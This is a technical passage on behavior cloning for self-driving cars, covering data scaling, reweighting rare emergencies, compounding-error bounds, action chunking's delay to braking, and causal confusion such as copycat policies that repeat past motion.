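Collecting more driving data could help. If the policy can distinguish emergencies from ordinary driving, a large enough log should eventually contain enough emergencies to learn from.

In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues introduced NoCrash, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator that ends a drive as a failure after any significant collision. It tests driving with no traffic, regular traffic and dense traffic. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an automated expert with access to the simulator's internal data, and repeated each training run with four random starting points. The 10-hour policies did best on most of the tests, including those in dense traffic. Even the best design completed only 42% of dense-traffic drives in the training town and 24% in a new town with new weather.

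"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" attributes the decline in driving performance with more data partly to a lack of diversity, since all 100 hours came from one small town with 2.9 kilometers of road. The policies also reacted better to vehicle models and colors that were common in the data, as frequency weighting would predict. Part of the decline came from cars that stopped and failed to start again, which is a problem of causal confusion.

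In the same study, two policies trained with the same data and settings, but from different random starting points, braked quite differently. One was prone to rear-end collisions, and the other kept stopping when there was no danger. A loss that depends so little on dangerous situations may leave much of the braking behavior to chance.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because later studies used far more varied data. Those studies consistently found that predictions keep improving with more driving data, but their findings conflict on what happens when the policy controls the car.

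Zheng and colleagues used 4 million demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths fell by about 12% each time the data doubled. The closed-loop safety score rose quickly at first, then more slowly after somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

Naumann and colleagues also found steady gains in open loop, though lane changes improved more slowly than lane keeping. They estimated what it would take to improve their smaller network beyond its 8,192-hour result:

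| Improvement in final position error | Additional driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

Their estimates tended to be optimistic in earlier checks, so the true figure may be higher. A larger network would reduce it considerably. In closed loop, the policies stopped improving much earlier. The distance they drove before leaving the road leveled off at about one kilometer once the training data reached 256 hours. That test covered only two highway scenarios with hardly any traffic, so it is better evidence about recoveries than about emergencies.

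The best evidence for collecting more data comes from Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo. They had 447,000 hours of driving by trained safety drivers, which would include about 7,800 near-crashes at the 100-Car rate, although such careful drivers probably had fewer. As they increased the network size, data and computation together, failures in closed-loop simulation fell steadily on scenarios selected for interest and diversity. They counted a drive as a failure if the policy collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the total doesn't show whether emergency braking improved or the policy only learned to match people's pace.

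In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the insides of policies trained on different amounts of data to see what the extra data had changed. The policies were cloned from nine-second scenes in Waymo's public data and improved little after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the network's internal signals to predict where another vehicle would go next. If the classifier succeeds, the network has encoded that vehicle's likely movement.

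With more data, the policies became better at ignoring irrelevant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still identified the dangerous vehicle too late. When Jeon and colleagues corrected the mistaken prediction inside the network, the plan often became safer, so the policies could use a correct prediction but didn't make one in time. Theodoridis and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem in the Alpamayo models, which often mentioned the pedestrian but drove on. Training on more ordinary driving may not fix either problem.

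### Selecting and reweighting rare driving

If the problem is that rare maneuvers appear too seldom in the training data, developers can discard some of the ordinary driving, sample the rare examples more often, or multiply the loss on those examples by a weight.

Developers must first find the examples. For the *WOD-E2E* dataset (2025), Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of logs with automatic filters, which kept 0.1% of the distance. Human reviewers then rejected most of the results, leaving 0.03%. For *nuReasoning* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues assembled about 105 hours of difficult driving from the logs of Motional, an automated-driving company. They kept an unusual event only if it changed what the car did, for instance by making it brake or change lanes. A strange vehicle that the car simply passed didn't qualify. This criterion suits cloning because the policy learns something new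 only when the action changes.

Discarding most ordinary driving still leaves emergencies rare in the training data. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes how developers selected data for a world model, a network that predicts how a driving scene will unfold. They kept every clip with any of 114 rare tags, including hard braking, and discarded nearly three-quarters of the whole collection, which raised the share of rare clips by a factor of 3.74. The same increase would raise emergencies from 15 frames per million to only 56.

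Modest changes to the mix of training data can still help. Zheng and colleagues doubled the number of examples of two kinds of side-road scenario in which their policy did badly, while keeping the size of the dataset constant. Path errors in those scenarios fell by 9.7% to 16.9%. Quadrupling the examples reduced the errors by 22.8% to 32.9%. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen demonstrations thus reduced errors in these scenarios about as much as doubling the entire dataset did in the average scenario, at least in open loop.

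Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in closed loop in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. They used 14,000 hours of Waymo driving, split into ten-second segments. In about half of a random sample of segments, nobody else on the road was moving. Waymo had already simulated many segments with experimental planners in control, and the researchers trained a network on the results to predict how likely a planner was to have a collision or near miss in a given segment. They used its predictions to rank the segments by difficulty, trained policies on different selections, and tested them on 20,000 ordinary segments.

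| Training data | Collisions | All failures | Progress relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39% | 3.66% | 79.4% |
| Gradual shift toward hard segments | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

"All failures" also includes leaving the road or the planned route. Training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it. Training on the hardest tenth reduced collisions, but the policy did no better on easy segments, and sometimes did worse, because it had seen so few of them. The gradual shift, which began with the natural mix and used 10% of the data, gave the lowest failure rate in the table.

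Another pair of runs tested the weighting itself. Both drew segments more often from groups with a high loss, which were mostly the hard ones. One run counted every drawn segment in full, and its policy collided in 1.06% of test segments. The other scaled the losses so that each group counted according to its natural frequency, and its policy collided in 1.99%, more than with no special selection. The benefit evidently came from giving hard segments more weight in the loss, since showing them more often was not enough. The second run may have done especially badly because the few easy segments it drew had very large weights, which makes training noisy. Training also combined cloning with an adversarial method, in which a second network tries to distinguish the policy's driving from the human's, so the numbers may differ for pure cloning.

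*Mining the Long Tail* (2025) reports a similar benefit for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded driving and a reward. All six methods of favoring critical moments beat uniform sampling. Weighting individual moments improved quick reactions more than weighting whole scenarios, which helped more with reaching the destination.

True emergencies require much larger weights than any of these studies used. To give the 380 emergency frames in the 60-day log just 1% of the total weight, a developer would have to count each about 700 times. A standard formula for the effective sample size,

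$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

gives the number of equally weighted examples that would produce an equally noisy average. Here it falls from 26 million to about 3.3 million. The real loss is greater, because the 380 frames come from only 25 events. If one of those drivers was looking at a phone, the late reaction also counts 700 times.

Extra weight on rare maneuvers can also cause false alarms. In the scenes that look alike, where 1% of drivers braked at 8 m/s², counting each braking example 15 times raises its share to 13%, and minimizing squared error then produces braking at about 1 m/s² in every such scene. With a weight of 100, hard braking becomes the most likely action, and a car that always takes that action makes 99 needless emergency stops for each one it needs. That might be right if a collision is bad enough, but then the weight should come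 from an estimate of harm rather than from how rare the braking was. In scenes that the policy can distinguish, extra weight only helps it learn the best action sooner, without changing what that action is.

Sudhakar and colleagues gave extra weight, up to a maximum of 15, to examples in which the driver later slowed down or accelerated markedly. They also trained the network to identify traffic lights and stop lines. With both changes, the share of red-light cases in which the planned path overshot the stop line fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, while false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The reweighting probably did not cause the rise in false stops, because the traffic-light training alone raised them to 4.0%. Even at the maximum weight, emergencies that make up 15 of every million examples would account for only about 225 millionths of the total weight.

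Training can also favor the wrong examples. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, added the recorded paths of nearby vehicles to the training data as if their drivers had been demonstrators. These paths are appealing because other drivers sometimes have emergencies while the recording car waits at a light. Baniodeh and colleagues estimate that ten miles of observing other vehicles are as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstrations.

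Sonmez and colleagues favored vehicles that changed direction a lot. This brings in turns and lane changes but misses straight-line emergency braking, the most common evasive maneuver. With 1,000 training scenarios and the strongest preference for such vehicles, their planner's collision score improved from 83.0 to 85.9 out of 100, but its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 92.5 to 83.0.

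Selection and weighting can only amplify examples already in the log, and a log of good driving may contain no recoveries from half a meter off center.

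## How small errors lead to situations missing from the data

Human drivers rarely need a large recovery, but a cloned policy may need one because its own errors affect what it sees next. If it steers badly, its next image comes from a slightly different place on the road. Most supervised learning has no such feedback. For example, mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect which photographs a program gets next. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, treats this feedback as perhaps the most important difference between imitation and ordinary prediction.

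### From a small steering error to the edge of the road

In the earlier example, a car on an empty road points one degree away from its lane. The view still resembles those in the log, and if the policy accurately copies the small corrections recorded there, the car straightens out. If its correction is too weak, the car is soon half a meter off center.

After a small steering error, the lane markings appear in parts of the camera image where they hardly ever appear in the log of human driving. The network has trained on few such images, so its next error is likely to be larger than the first. That error produces an even less familiar view. When the car nears the edge of the road, the log may contain no example of a recovery for the network to copy.

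Error on held-out data does not reveal this problem, because the held-out frames come from the same well-centered driving. Bagnell describes a racing game in which a program recorded screen images and steering angles while a person drove around a track. A linear predictor trained to map the images to steering angles had errors on held-out images close to its training errors, so it had not just memorized the data. The car still failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra data fixed that. The failures almost disappeared when a teacher also labeled the situations that the learner had reached, a method known as DAgger, so a linear predictor was good enough for the task.

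### How fast the cost can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a drive consists of $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert, averaged over the situations that arise when the expert drives. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy, then

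$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The reasoning is short. Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, it is in the same situation that the expert would be in, and it has cost no more. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, the policy's error rate at that step in the expert's situations. After that there is no guarantee at all, so the rest of the drive could cost up to $T$. Adding up the steps gives

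$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \times T = T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$$

because the average of the $\varepsilon_t$ is $\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ (five seconds of driving at 20 decisions per second), the policy would make 0.1 wrong decisions per drive on average if errors had no effect on later situations. The upper bound on the extra cost is 10, a hundred times as much.

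Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach the bound. Suppose the policy gets the first decision wrong 10% of the time and would make no other errors in the expert's situations. Its average error rate over a drive of 100 decisions is still 0.001. If a wrong first decision makes every decision in the drive cost 1, the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100, or 10. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the drive and the policy never recovers from one, the expected extra cost is about 4.9.

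Real drives should usually do much better than this bound, which also stops being informative on long drives. For a minute of driving, $T$ is 1,200 and $T^2\varepsilon$ is 1,440, which is more than the maximum possible loss for the drive. Bagnell recommends thinking of $T$ as the time over which a mistake continues to matter, not as the actual number of decisions. A car that always returns to the lane center within three seconds has an effective horizon of about 60 decisions, however long the trip.

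### When an expert could still put things right

Ross and colleagues also proved a bound that depends on how much damage a single error does. The recoverability $u$ is the largest extra cost of one wrong action when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. (A small $u$ therefore means that errors are easy to recover from.) The bound is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches.

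To see why, imagine a series of drives. The expert makes every decision in the first drive. In the next, the policy makes the first decision and the expert makes the rest, then the policy makes the first two, and so on until it makes all $T$. Each drive switches one more decision from the expert to the policy, and the expert makes all the later ones. Each switch therefore adds at most $u$, and only if the policy and the expert disagree on that decision. Adding up all $T$ switches gives $uT\varepsilon$.

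With the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 0.1 if $u$ is 1, 0.5 if $u$ is 5, and 10 if $u$ is 100, which equals the quadratic bound.

The two bounds use different error rates, and behavior cloning measures only the rate in situations the expert encountered. A policy could disagree with the expert in 0.1% of logged frames but in 20% of frames where the car is half a meter off center. Developers can find the second rate only by letting the policy drive and asking an expert what it should have done.

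Lane drift has a small $u$. An expert who takes over half a meter off center on an empty road is back in the middle a few seconds later, and nobody is hurt. Emergencies are different. Suppose that a car is traveling at 15 meters per second, or 54 km/h, when an obstacle appears 16 meters ahead. Braking at 8 meters per second squared, the car needs

$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 14.1 \text{ meters}$$

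to stop, so it has just under two meters to spare. The table shows the effect of braking later, assuming that the brakes reach full force at once.

| Delay before braking | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 m | Stops 1.9 m short |
| 0.1 s | 14.5 m | Stops 0.4 m short |
| 0.25 s | 12.3 m | Hits at 5.4 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 8.5 m | Hits at 9.4 m/s |
| 1 s | 1 m | Hits at 14.5 m/s |

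After half a second, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 meters per second (34 km/h), even if a perfect driver takes over at that moment and brakes fully. Swerving might still avoid the collision if the next lane is free, but on a narrow street it often isn't.

A single late decision can cause a collision. At 20 decisions per second, a car that waits one more decision after the last point at which it could still stop travels another 75 centimeters before braking and hits the obstacle at about 3.5 meters per second. If a collision counts as a cost of 1 on every remaining decision, $u$ is close to $T$, and $uT\varepsilon$ is about as large as $T^2\varepsilon$.

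Whether the car can recover from an error therefore depends on how much time is left. If the same obstacle were 40 meters away, the car could still stop after a half-second delay, because it would have 32.5 meters left. Near-crashes, almost by definition, leave little time. Extra training data from 8.5 meters away could teach a policy to brake fully and reduce the impact, but only a correct decision half a second earlier could prevent it.

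### Easy, moderate and hard problems

Cloning often works, though it rarely would if the quadratic bound described typical behavior. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain this by dividing imitation problems into three regimes. They assume unlimited data to separate compounding errors from a shortage of examples.

| Regime | Can the policy match the expert exactly? | Does the expert visit every situation the policy reaches? | Limit on the extra cost of cloning |
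|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Zero |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | The smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ |
| Hard | No | No | $T^2\varepsilon$ |

In the easy regime, some setting of the network's weights reproduces the expert's behavior exactly, so enough data and training bring $\varepsilon$ down to zero. Many standard tests are this easy. On a simulated two-legged walker, a policy cloned from 25 demonstrations scored 5,349 on average, compared with 5,496 for its expert. Spencer and colleagues had trouble finding a common benchmark on which cloning did badly, and they saw this as a fault in the benchmarks. They thought real robots and cars often face harder problems.

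In the Goldilocks regime, some error is unavoidable, but the expert's data covers every situation at least thinly. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy is in a situation and how often the expert is. If a policy spends 1% of its time half a meter off center, human drivers spend 0.01% of theirs there, and no other situation has a higher ratio, then $C$ is 100. With $u = 1$ and the earlier values of $T$ and $\varepsilon$, the limit is again 10. If $C$ were 10, the limit would be 1.

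Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE for this regime. In one version, developers run the policy in a simulator to estimate which recorded situations it encounters more often than the expert did, then give those recordings more weight. If the estimates are accurate enough, the extra error grows only in proportion to $T$, and developers don't have to ask the expert anything new. But if human drivers never visited a situation, there is no recording to reweight. The problem is then in the hard regime, and somebody has to ask the expert what to do in that situation.

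For a car, small drifts probably belong to the Goldilocks regime and large ones to the hard regime. Developers can move the boundary between the two by changing how they collect data, for example by starting each demonstration slightly off center, as Kieto did.

These regimes fit emergencies somewhat less well. A pedestrian steps out in front of a car driven by a learned policy about as often as in front of a human driver in the same traffic. At the first moment of the emergency, the ratio of the policy's state density to the expert's is therefore close to 1, and a method that corrects covariate shift leaves the weight of those frames almost unchanged. They make up only about 15 in a million frames, so a policy could get every one wrong and, if it made no other errors, have an $\varepsilon$ of 0.000015.

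Once the car has failed to brake, it enters situations that good drivers avoid, but help may come too late. Spencer and colleagues describe an artificial problem in which no later action can undo a mistake, and the extra cost can reach $T^2\varepsilon$ for every imitation algorithm, including those that consult the expert during training.

### Can a different loss remove the penalty?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a 2024 paper by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, challenged the idea that cloning must perform poorly over long horizons. It showed that the quadratic penalty can disappear without new expert data if cloning uses a logarithmic loss, the probabilistic loss described earlier.

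The argument is easiest to follow for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Consider a fixed list of candidate policies, one of which matches the expert exactly. Suppose that some other candidate would depart from the expert at some point in 1% of drives. After a few hundred recorded drives, it has almost certainly disagreed with the expert at least once. If it gave zero probability to what the expert did, its logarithmic loss is infinite, so training rejects it. The candidates that survive $n$ recorded drives are those that rarely depart from the expert over a whole drive. Up to a constant factor, the extra cost is at most

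$$\frac{R \,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates and $R$ is the most that a drive can cost in total.

With a million candidate policies and 10,000 recorded drives, there is a 99% chance that every surviving candidate departs from the expert in less than 0.2% of drives. This bound does not depend on the length of the drives, because the extra chances for a policy to go wrong on a longer drive are also extra chances for the recording to expose a bad candidate.

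The result depends on several assumptions:

- One of the candidates can reproduce the expert's behavior.
- The number of candidates does not grow with the length of the drive, as it would if the policy used different weights at every step.
- The total cost $R$ has a fixed limit. If every decision can cost up to 1, then $R$ equals $T$ and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$, though still not with its square.
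- The expert is deterministic. For an expert who sometimes acts differently in the same situation, the error generally shrinks more slowly as data accumulates.

A policy that learns from human drivers probably fails the first condition, because its sensors miss some of what the driver perceives. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) provides some evidence that this matters. In its experiments, the learner saw only part of the situation, and errors grew strongly with the horizon for cloned policies but less for policies trained with DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the learner could match the expert. The learner's inability to represent the expert may therefore be a more basic cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data.

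Even if every assumption held, the guarantee would be too coarse to rule out failures in rare emergencies. Suppose a certain kind of emergency occurs in one drive in 20,000. A candidate that fails it every time, but otherwise matches the expert, differs from the expert in 0.005% of drives, far below the 0.2% limit. There is also about a 60% chance that none of the 10,000 recorded drives contains the emergency, in which case the logarithmic loss can't reject the candidate for failing it.

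### Why continuous steering is harder

The argument about surviving candidates also requires exact agreement between policy and expert. That makes sense for a choice among words or chess moves, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. If the driver steers to 0.0130 and the policy to 0.0131, they count as disagreeing, even though the car follows almost the same path.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple class of functions for which a learner's average error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as data accumulates. Yet the learner's predictions are wrong 100% of the time if only exact agreement counts as correct. A developer could make exact agreement possible by rounding steering to a few hundred fixed angles, but the rounding errors may themselves compound.

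Their main result is a set of problems in which small errors grow exponentially. A simplified version has a single number $x_t$, which could be the car's distance from the lane center. It changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = \xi \rho\, x_t + a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $\rho$ is greater than 1, and $\xi$ is either +1 or −1. The expert knows $\xi$, but the learner doesn't. Suppose that the expert keeps the car exactly at zero, so the recordings look the same for both values of $\xi$ and give no information about how to get back.

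If the policy responds in proportion to the deviation, with $a_t = kx_t$, each step multiplies the deviation by $|\rho + k|$ in one case and $|{-\rho} + k|$ in the other. No choice of $k$ makes both factors smaller than $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 1.2, a deviation of one centimeter can grow to 38 centimeters in 20 decisions, which take one second, even though the policy matches every recorded action.

This version would be unstable if left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a stronger result for systems that settle down by themselves and also settle down under the expert's control. In some such systems, the ratio between the policy's error when it drives and its error on the expert's data grows like $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling. Over 100 decisions, $1.05^T$ is about 130. The conditions are:

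- The states and actions are continuous, and the learner doesn't know exactly how actions change the state.
- The learner can't practice or consult the expert after receiving the demonstrations.
- The expert's data doesn't cover the directions in which the policy's errors lead.
- The policy responds smoothly to the current state, without memory, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

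The result applies to any training algorithm that produces such a policy, including offline reinforcement learning from the same recordings. If the system can also be unstable when left alone, the error can grow as fast as $2^T$, and even policies with memory or more complicated randomness can't always avoid this growth.

In a simulation of a stable system, plain behavior cloning became better at predicting held-out actions but worse at controlling the system as training progressed. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies because the system was stable enough to absorb them.

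These theorems prove that such problems exist, but they don't show that lane keeping is one of them. Developers know a lot about how a car responds to steering, and they can test a policy in a simulator before it drives on a road. Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the exponential growth by considering only policies that keep the system stable. It is much harder to know how other drivers will react to an unusual maneuver, so the result may be more relevant to merging in dense traffic than to staying in an empty lane.

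Plain cloning also keeps the error roughly proportional to the length of the drive when the expert's states cover the surrounding region well and both the expert and the policy act smoothly. One way to get such coverage is to add small random disturbances while the expert drives. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends this kind of exploratory data for continuous control. Disturbing the steering would provide many off-center views, each followed by a real recovery, but it would not add new emergencies to the data.

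### A remedy for drift that delays braking

Action chunking, the other remedy in that title, means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out before using new observations of the road. It reduced compounding errors in the simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, as did diffusion planners, whose randomness can vary with the situation.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tested the common explanation that chunking works because the policy makes fewer decisions. It compared chunked policies with delayed ones, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an earlier state. The delayed policies performed about as well as the chunked ones, even though they made as many decisions as ordinary policies. The benefit seems to come from predicting actions from past states, which weakens the link between the latest error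 and the next action.

In the worst case, an ordinary policy's errors double at every step. If the policy predicts chunks of $k$ actions, errors can grow as fast as $(k+1)^{T/k}$ over $T$ steps, a factor of about 1.5 per step for chunks of four and 1.3 for chunks of eight. A delayed policy reduces worst-case growth by the same amount.

Both methods delay the car's response in an emergency. At 20 decisions per second, a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.4 seconds. If an obstacle appears 16 meters ahead just after a chunk begins, a car traveling at 15 meters per second covers 6 meters before the policy can respond. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at about 8 meters per second. A policy that always acts on a view 0.4 seconds old would hit it at the same speed. Shorter chunks or a separate emergency braking system would reduce the danger, but a developer who tested the policy only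 on an empty road would see that lane keeping had improved without noticing that braking was delayed.

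## How a cloned driver mistakes the effects of braking for its causes

When a driver brakes, the car's sensors record a falling speed and scenery that approaches more slowly. A policy can use these effects to predict the driver's next action, because someone who was braking a tenth of a second ago is usually still braking. But the effects don't explain why the driver braked, and a policy that relies on them may fail to start braking when the car isn't already slowing down.

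This is a case of causal confusion, which means relying on a cue that accompanies the expert's action in the data but doesn't cause it. The standard account is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019).

### A light on the dashboard

De Haan and colleagues imagine two policies that use the same network and learn from the same drives. One receives images that include the dashboard, where an indicator light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the first policy doesn't brake and the light stays off.

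The arrows in the paper's causal diagram run forward in time. The scene a moment ago and the driver's action then determine everything the camera shows now, including the pedestrian and the brake light. Only some of these things influence what the driver does next, so the diagram has an arrow from the pedestrian to the brake but none from the light to the brake. The light and the next braking action are still correlated in the recordings because both depend on what happened a moment earlier.

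If someone switched the brake light on by hand on an empty road, the driver would carry on as before, which would show that the light doesn't cause braking. Driving logs don't include this experiment. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal the fault either, because they come from the same kind of driving, in which the light always follows the brake, so a policy that relies on the light still predicts them well. The pattern breaks only in closed loop, when the policy's own actions control the light.

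De Haan and colleagues measured how well a false cue predicts an expert's next action in MountainCar, a toy task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The false cue was the expert's previous action, which they added to the observation. It carried 0.65 bits of information about the next action, while the two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71. Standard statistical methods for finding causes in recorded data measure how much information each variable adds once the past is known. By that measure, none of the three variables added more than 0.03 bits, and the false cue added the most.

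### Right on 99.7% of frames

A policy can make this mistake even without a dashboard light. In the copycat problem, it repeats its recent motion instead of reacting to the scene. Wen, Lin and colleagues expect this when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily infer past actions from its observations (*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, 2020). Driving meets both conditions. Two consecutive camera images reveal much of the car's own motion, even if the developer withholds the speed and pedal readings.

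Suppose that a log contains one hour of driving at 10 frames per second, and that the driver changes action 100 times, for instance by moving from the gas to the brake. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only at the changes:

$$1 - \frac{100}{36{,}000} \approx 99.7\%$$

Suppose another policy reacts to the scene and catches nearly all of the changes, but makes small mistakes on 0.5% of frames, perhaps because the images are hard to interpret. It makes 180 errors, while the copier makes 100. If every error counts equally, the copier has the lower training loss.

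In closed loop, a model that has learned to copy the driver's previous action has no human action to copy, so it repeats its own. It never moves off if it starts at a red light, and it never brakes if it starts at a steady 50 km/h.

This problem is worst in emergency stops. In a three-second stop sampled five times a second, the driver brakes in 15 examples. In 14 of them the driver was already braking in the previous example, so copying the previous action gives roughly the right answer. The policy can learn to start braking only from the first example. The 60-day log described earlier, with its 25 near-crashes, contains about 380 emergency examples but at most 25 of these first examples, or about one per million. These also matter most, because in the earlier case with the obstacle 16 meters ahead, braking half a second late was enough to cause a collision.

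Removing the history would make copying much harder. However, a single image doesn't show whether the car ahead is slowing down, which is the most common reason for a near-crash with a vehicle ahead. The policy needs a series of images to detect how the scene is moving, and those images also show how its own car has been moving.

### Evidence that policies copy

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They trained a small network to predict a robot's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The cloned policy was easier to predict than its expert in every case, and for the hopper the prediction error was eight times smaller. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

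The clearest comparison in driving comes from experiments that Dequan Wang and colleagues published in 2019. They trained two policies with the same network design to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using an overhead view of the scene. One of them also received the car's past positions. De Haan and colleagues reprint the results:

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
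| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert better but drove worse. The collision counts vary so much that they are weak evidence alone, but that policy did worse on all three driving measures. The training procedure also disturbed the expert's driving, so practice at recovering from disturbances evidently didn't prevent the problem.

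Codevilla and colleagues found a related failure, which they call the inertia problem, in the CARLA simulator. Their policy received one image and the car's speed. In the training data, a car that is standing still nearly always stays still in the next frame, so the policy associated zero speed with no throttle. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again. The researchers counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before the time limit. The share of such failures grew as they added training data. The extra hours came from the same small town and contained the same long waits, so they may have reinforced the association.

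It is easy to count how often a stopped car fails to start. The opposite failure, in which a moving car fails to slow down, is harder to count because it usually ends in a collision, and collisions have many other causes. KE:SAI describes this second failure in its post on training a policy in a day. Most driving is uneventful, so a policy can predict most future speeds by extending the current one. It then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

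### The same past with a new destination

Most tests of copying use recordings in which the future follows closely from the past. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tried to break that connection. They took 3,888 scenes from Waymo's public data, kept the first second of each, and generated other destinations that the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight, which produced about 9,100 test cases. They then ran an imitation-trained planner on these cases in closed loop, with simple simulated drivers in the other vehicles.

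The planner proposes six paths. When it followed the most likely one, it reached the original destination in 51.0% of the 3,888 scenes. The larger set gave these results:

| | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, most likely path | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| Imitation, path closest to the goal | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Imitation plus reward | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

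The drop from 51.0% to 20.6% mostly follows from the test's design, so it isn't strong evidence of copying. The planner's most likely path doesn't depend on the destination. If the larger set includes the original goals, as the description suggests, a planner that reached those as often as before but no new ones would score about 22%. The second row is fairer because it lets the planner use any suitable path among its six. But the planner can still fail because none of those paths makes the required turn, whether or not it is copying its past motion.

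The version with reward, which did receive the destination as an input, reached far more goals but left the road three times as often as the fairer imitation version. The collision figures also need caution, because even a replay of the human's own drive collided in 17.6% of the original scenes. The simulated drivers didn't behave like the real ones, and the replay couldn't react to them.

The benchmark changes where the car should go without adding a hazard. *ReactBench-AD* comes closer to testing an emergency response, because its edited recordings keep the past motion and put a pedestrian in the car's path. Most models tested on these recordings planned to drive on. They may have been copying the past motion, but a shortage of hard braking in their training data would also explain the result.

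### Finding the real causes by experiment

De Haan and colleagues propose to find out which parts of the observation matter by letting the policy act. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the observation into separate factors. For images, a compression network turns each frame into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Train one network on observations with random factors hidden, and tell it which ones are hidden. It then contains a policy for every possible selection.
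3. Let the policy act with different selections, record the total reward each time, and estimate how much each factor contributes. Keep the factors that help.

With 30 factors there are about a billion possible selections, too many to try. The method instead assumes that each factor contributes separately to the score, so a few dozen trials are enough on the simplest tasks. The researchers also tested it on three Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen as a number. In two of them, it did as well as cloning from compressed images without the number. Randomly hiding inputs during training, as ChauffeurNet did with the car's past motion, helped less.

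Asking an expert what to do in selected situations, instead of using reward, worked on the simplest tasks but not on the Atari games.

De Haan and colleagues tested their solution only on toy problems, and driving would be harder in at least two ways. Testing the candidate policies would mean letting bad ones drive, including those that brake only when the light is on, so the trials would need a simulator. Speed is also both a false cue and a real reason to brake earlier, so a policy that ignored it would be dangerous too.

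### Removing the memory of the last action

The 2020 paper by Wen and colleagues addresses the copycat problem without any new driving. It splits the policy into two networks. The first turns recent observations into a list of features, and the second turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the expert's previous action from the features, while the first network learns to produce features that make this prediction fail.

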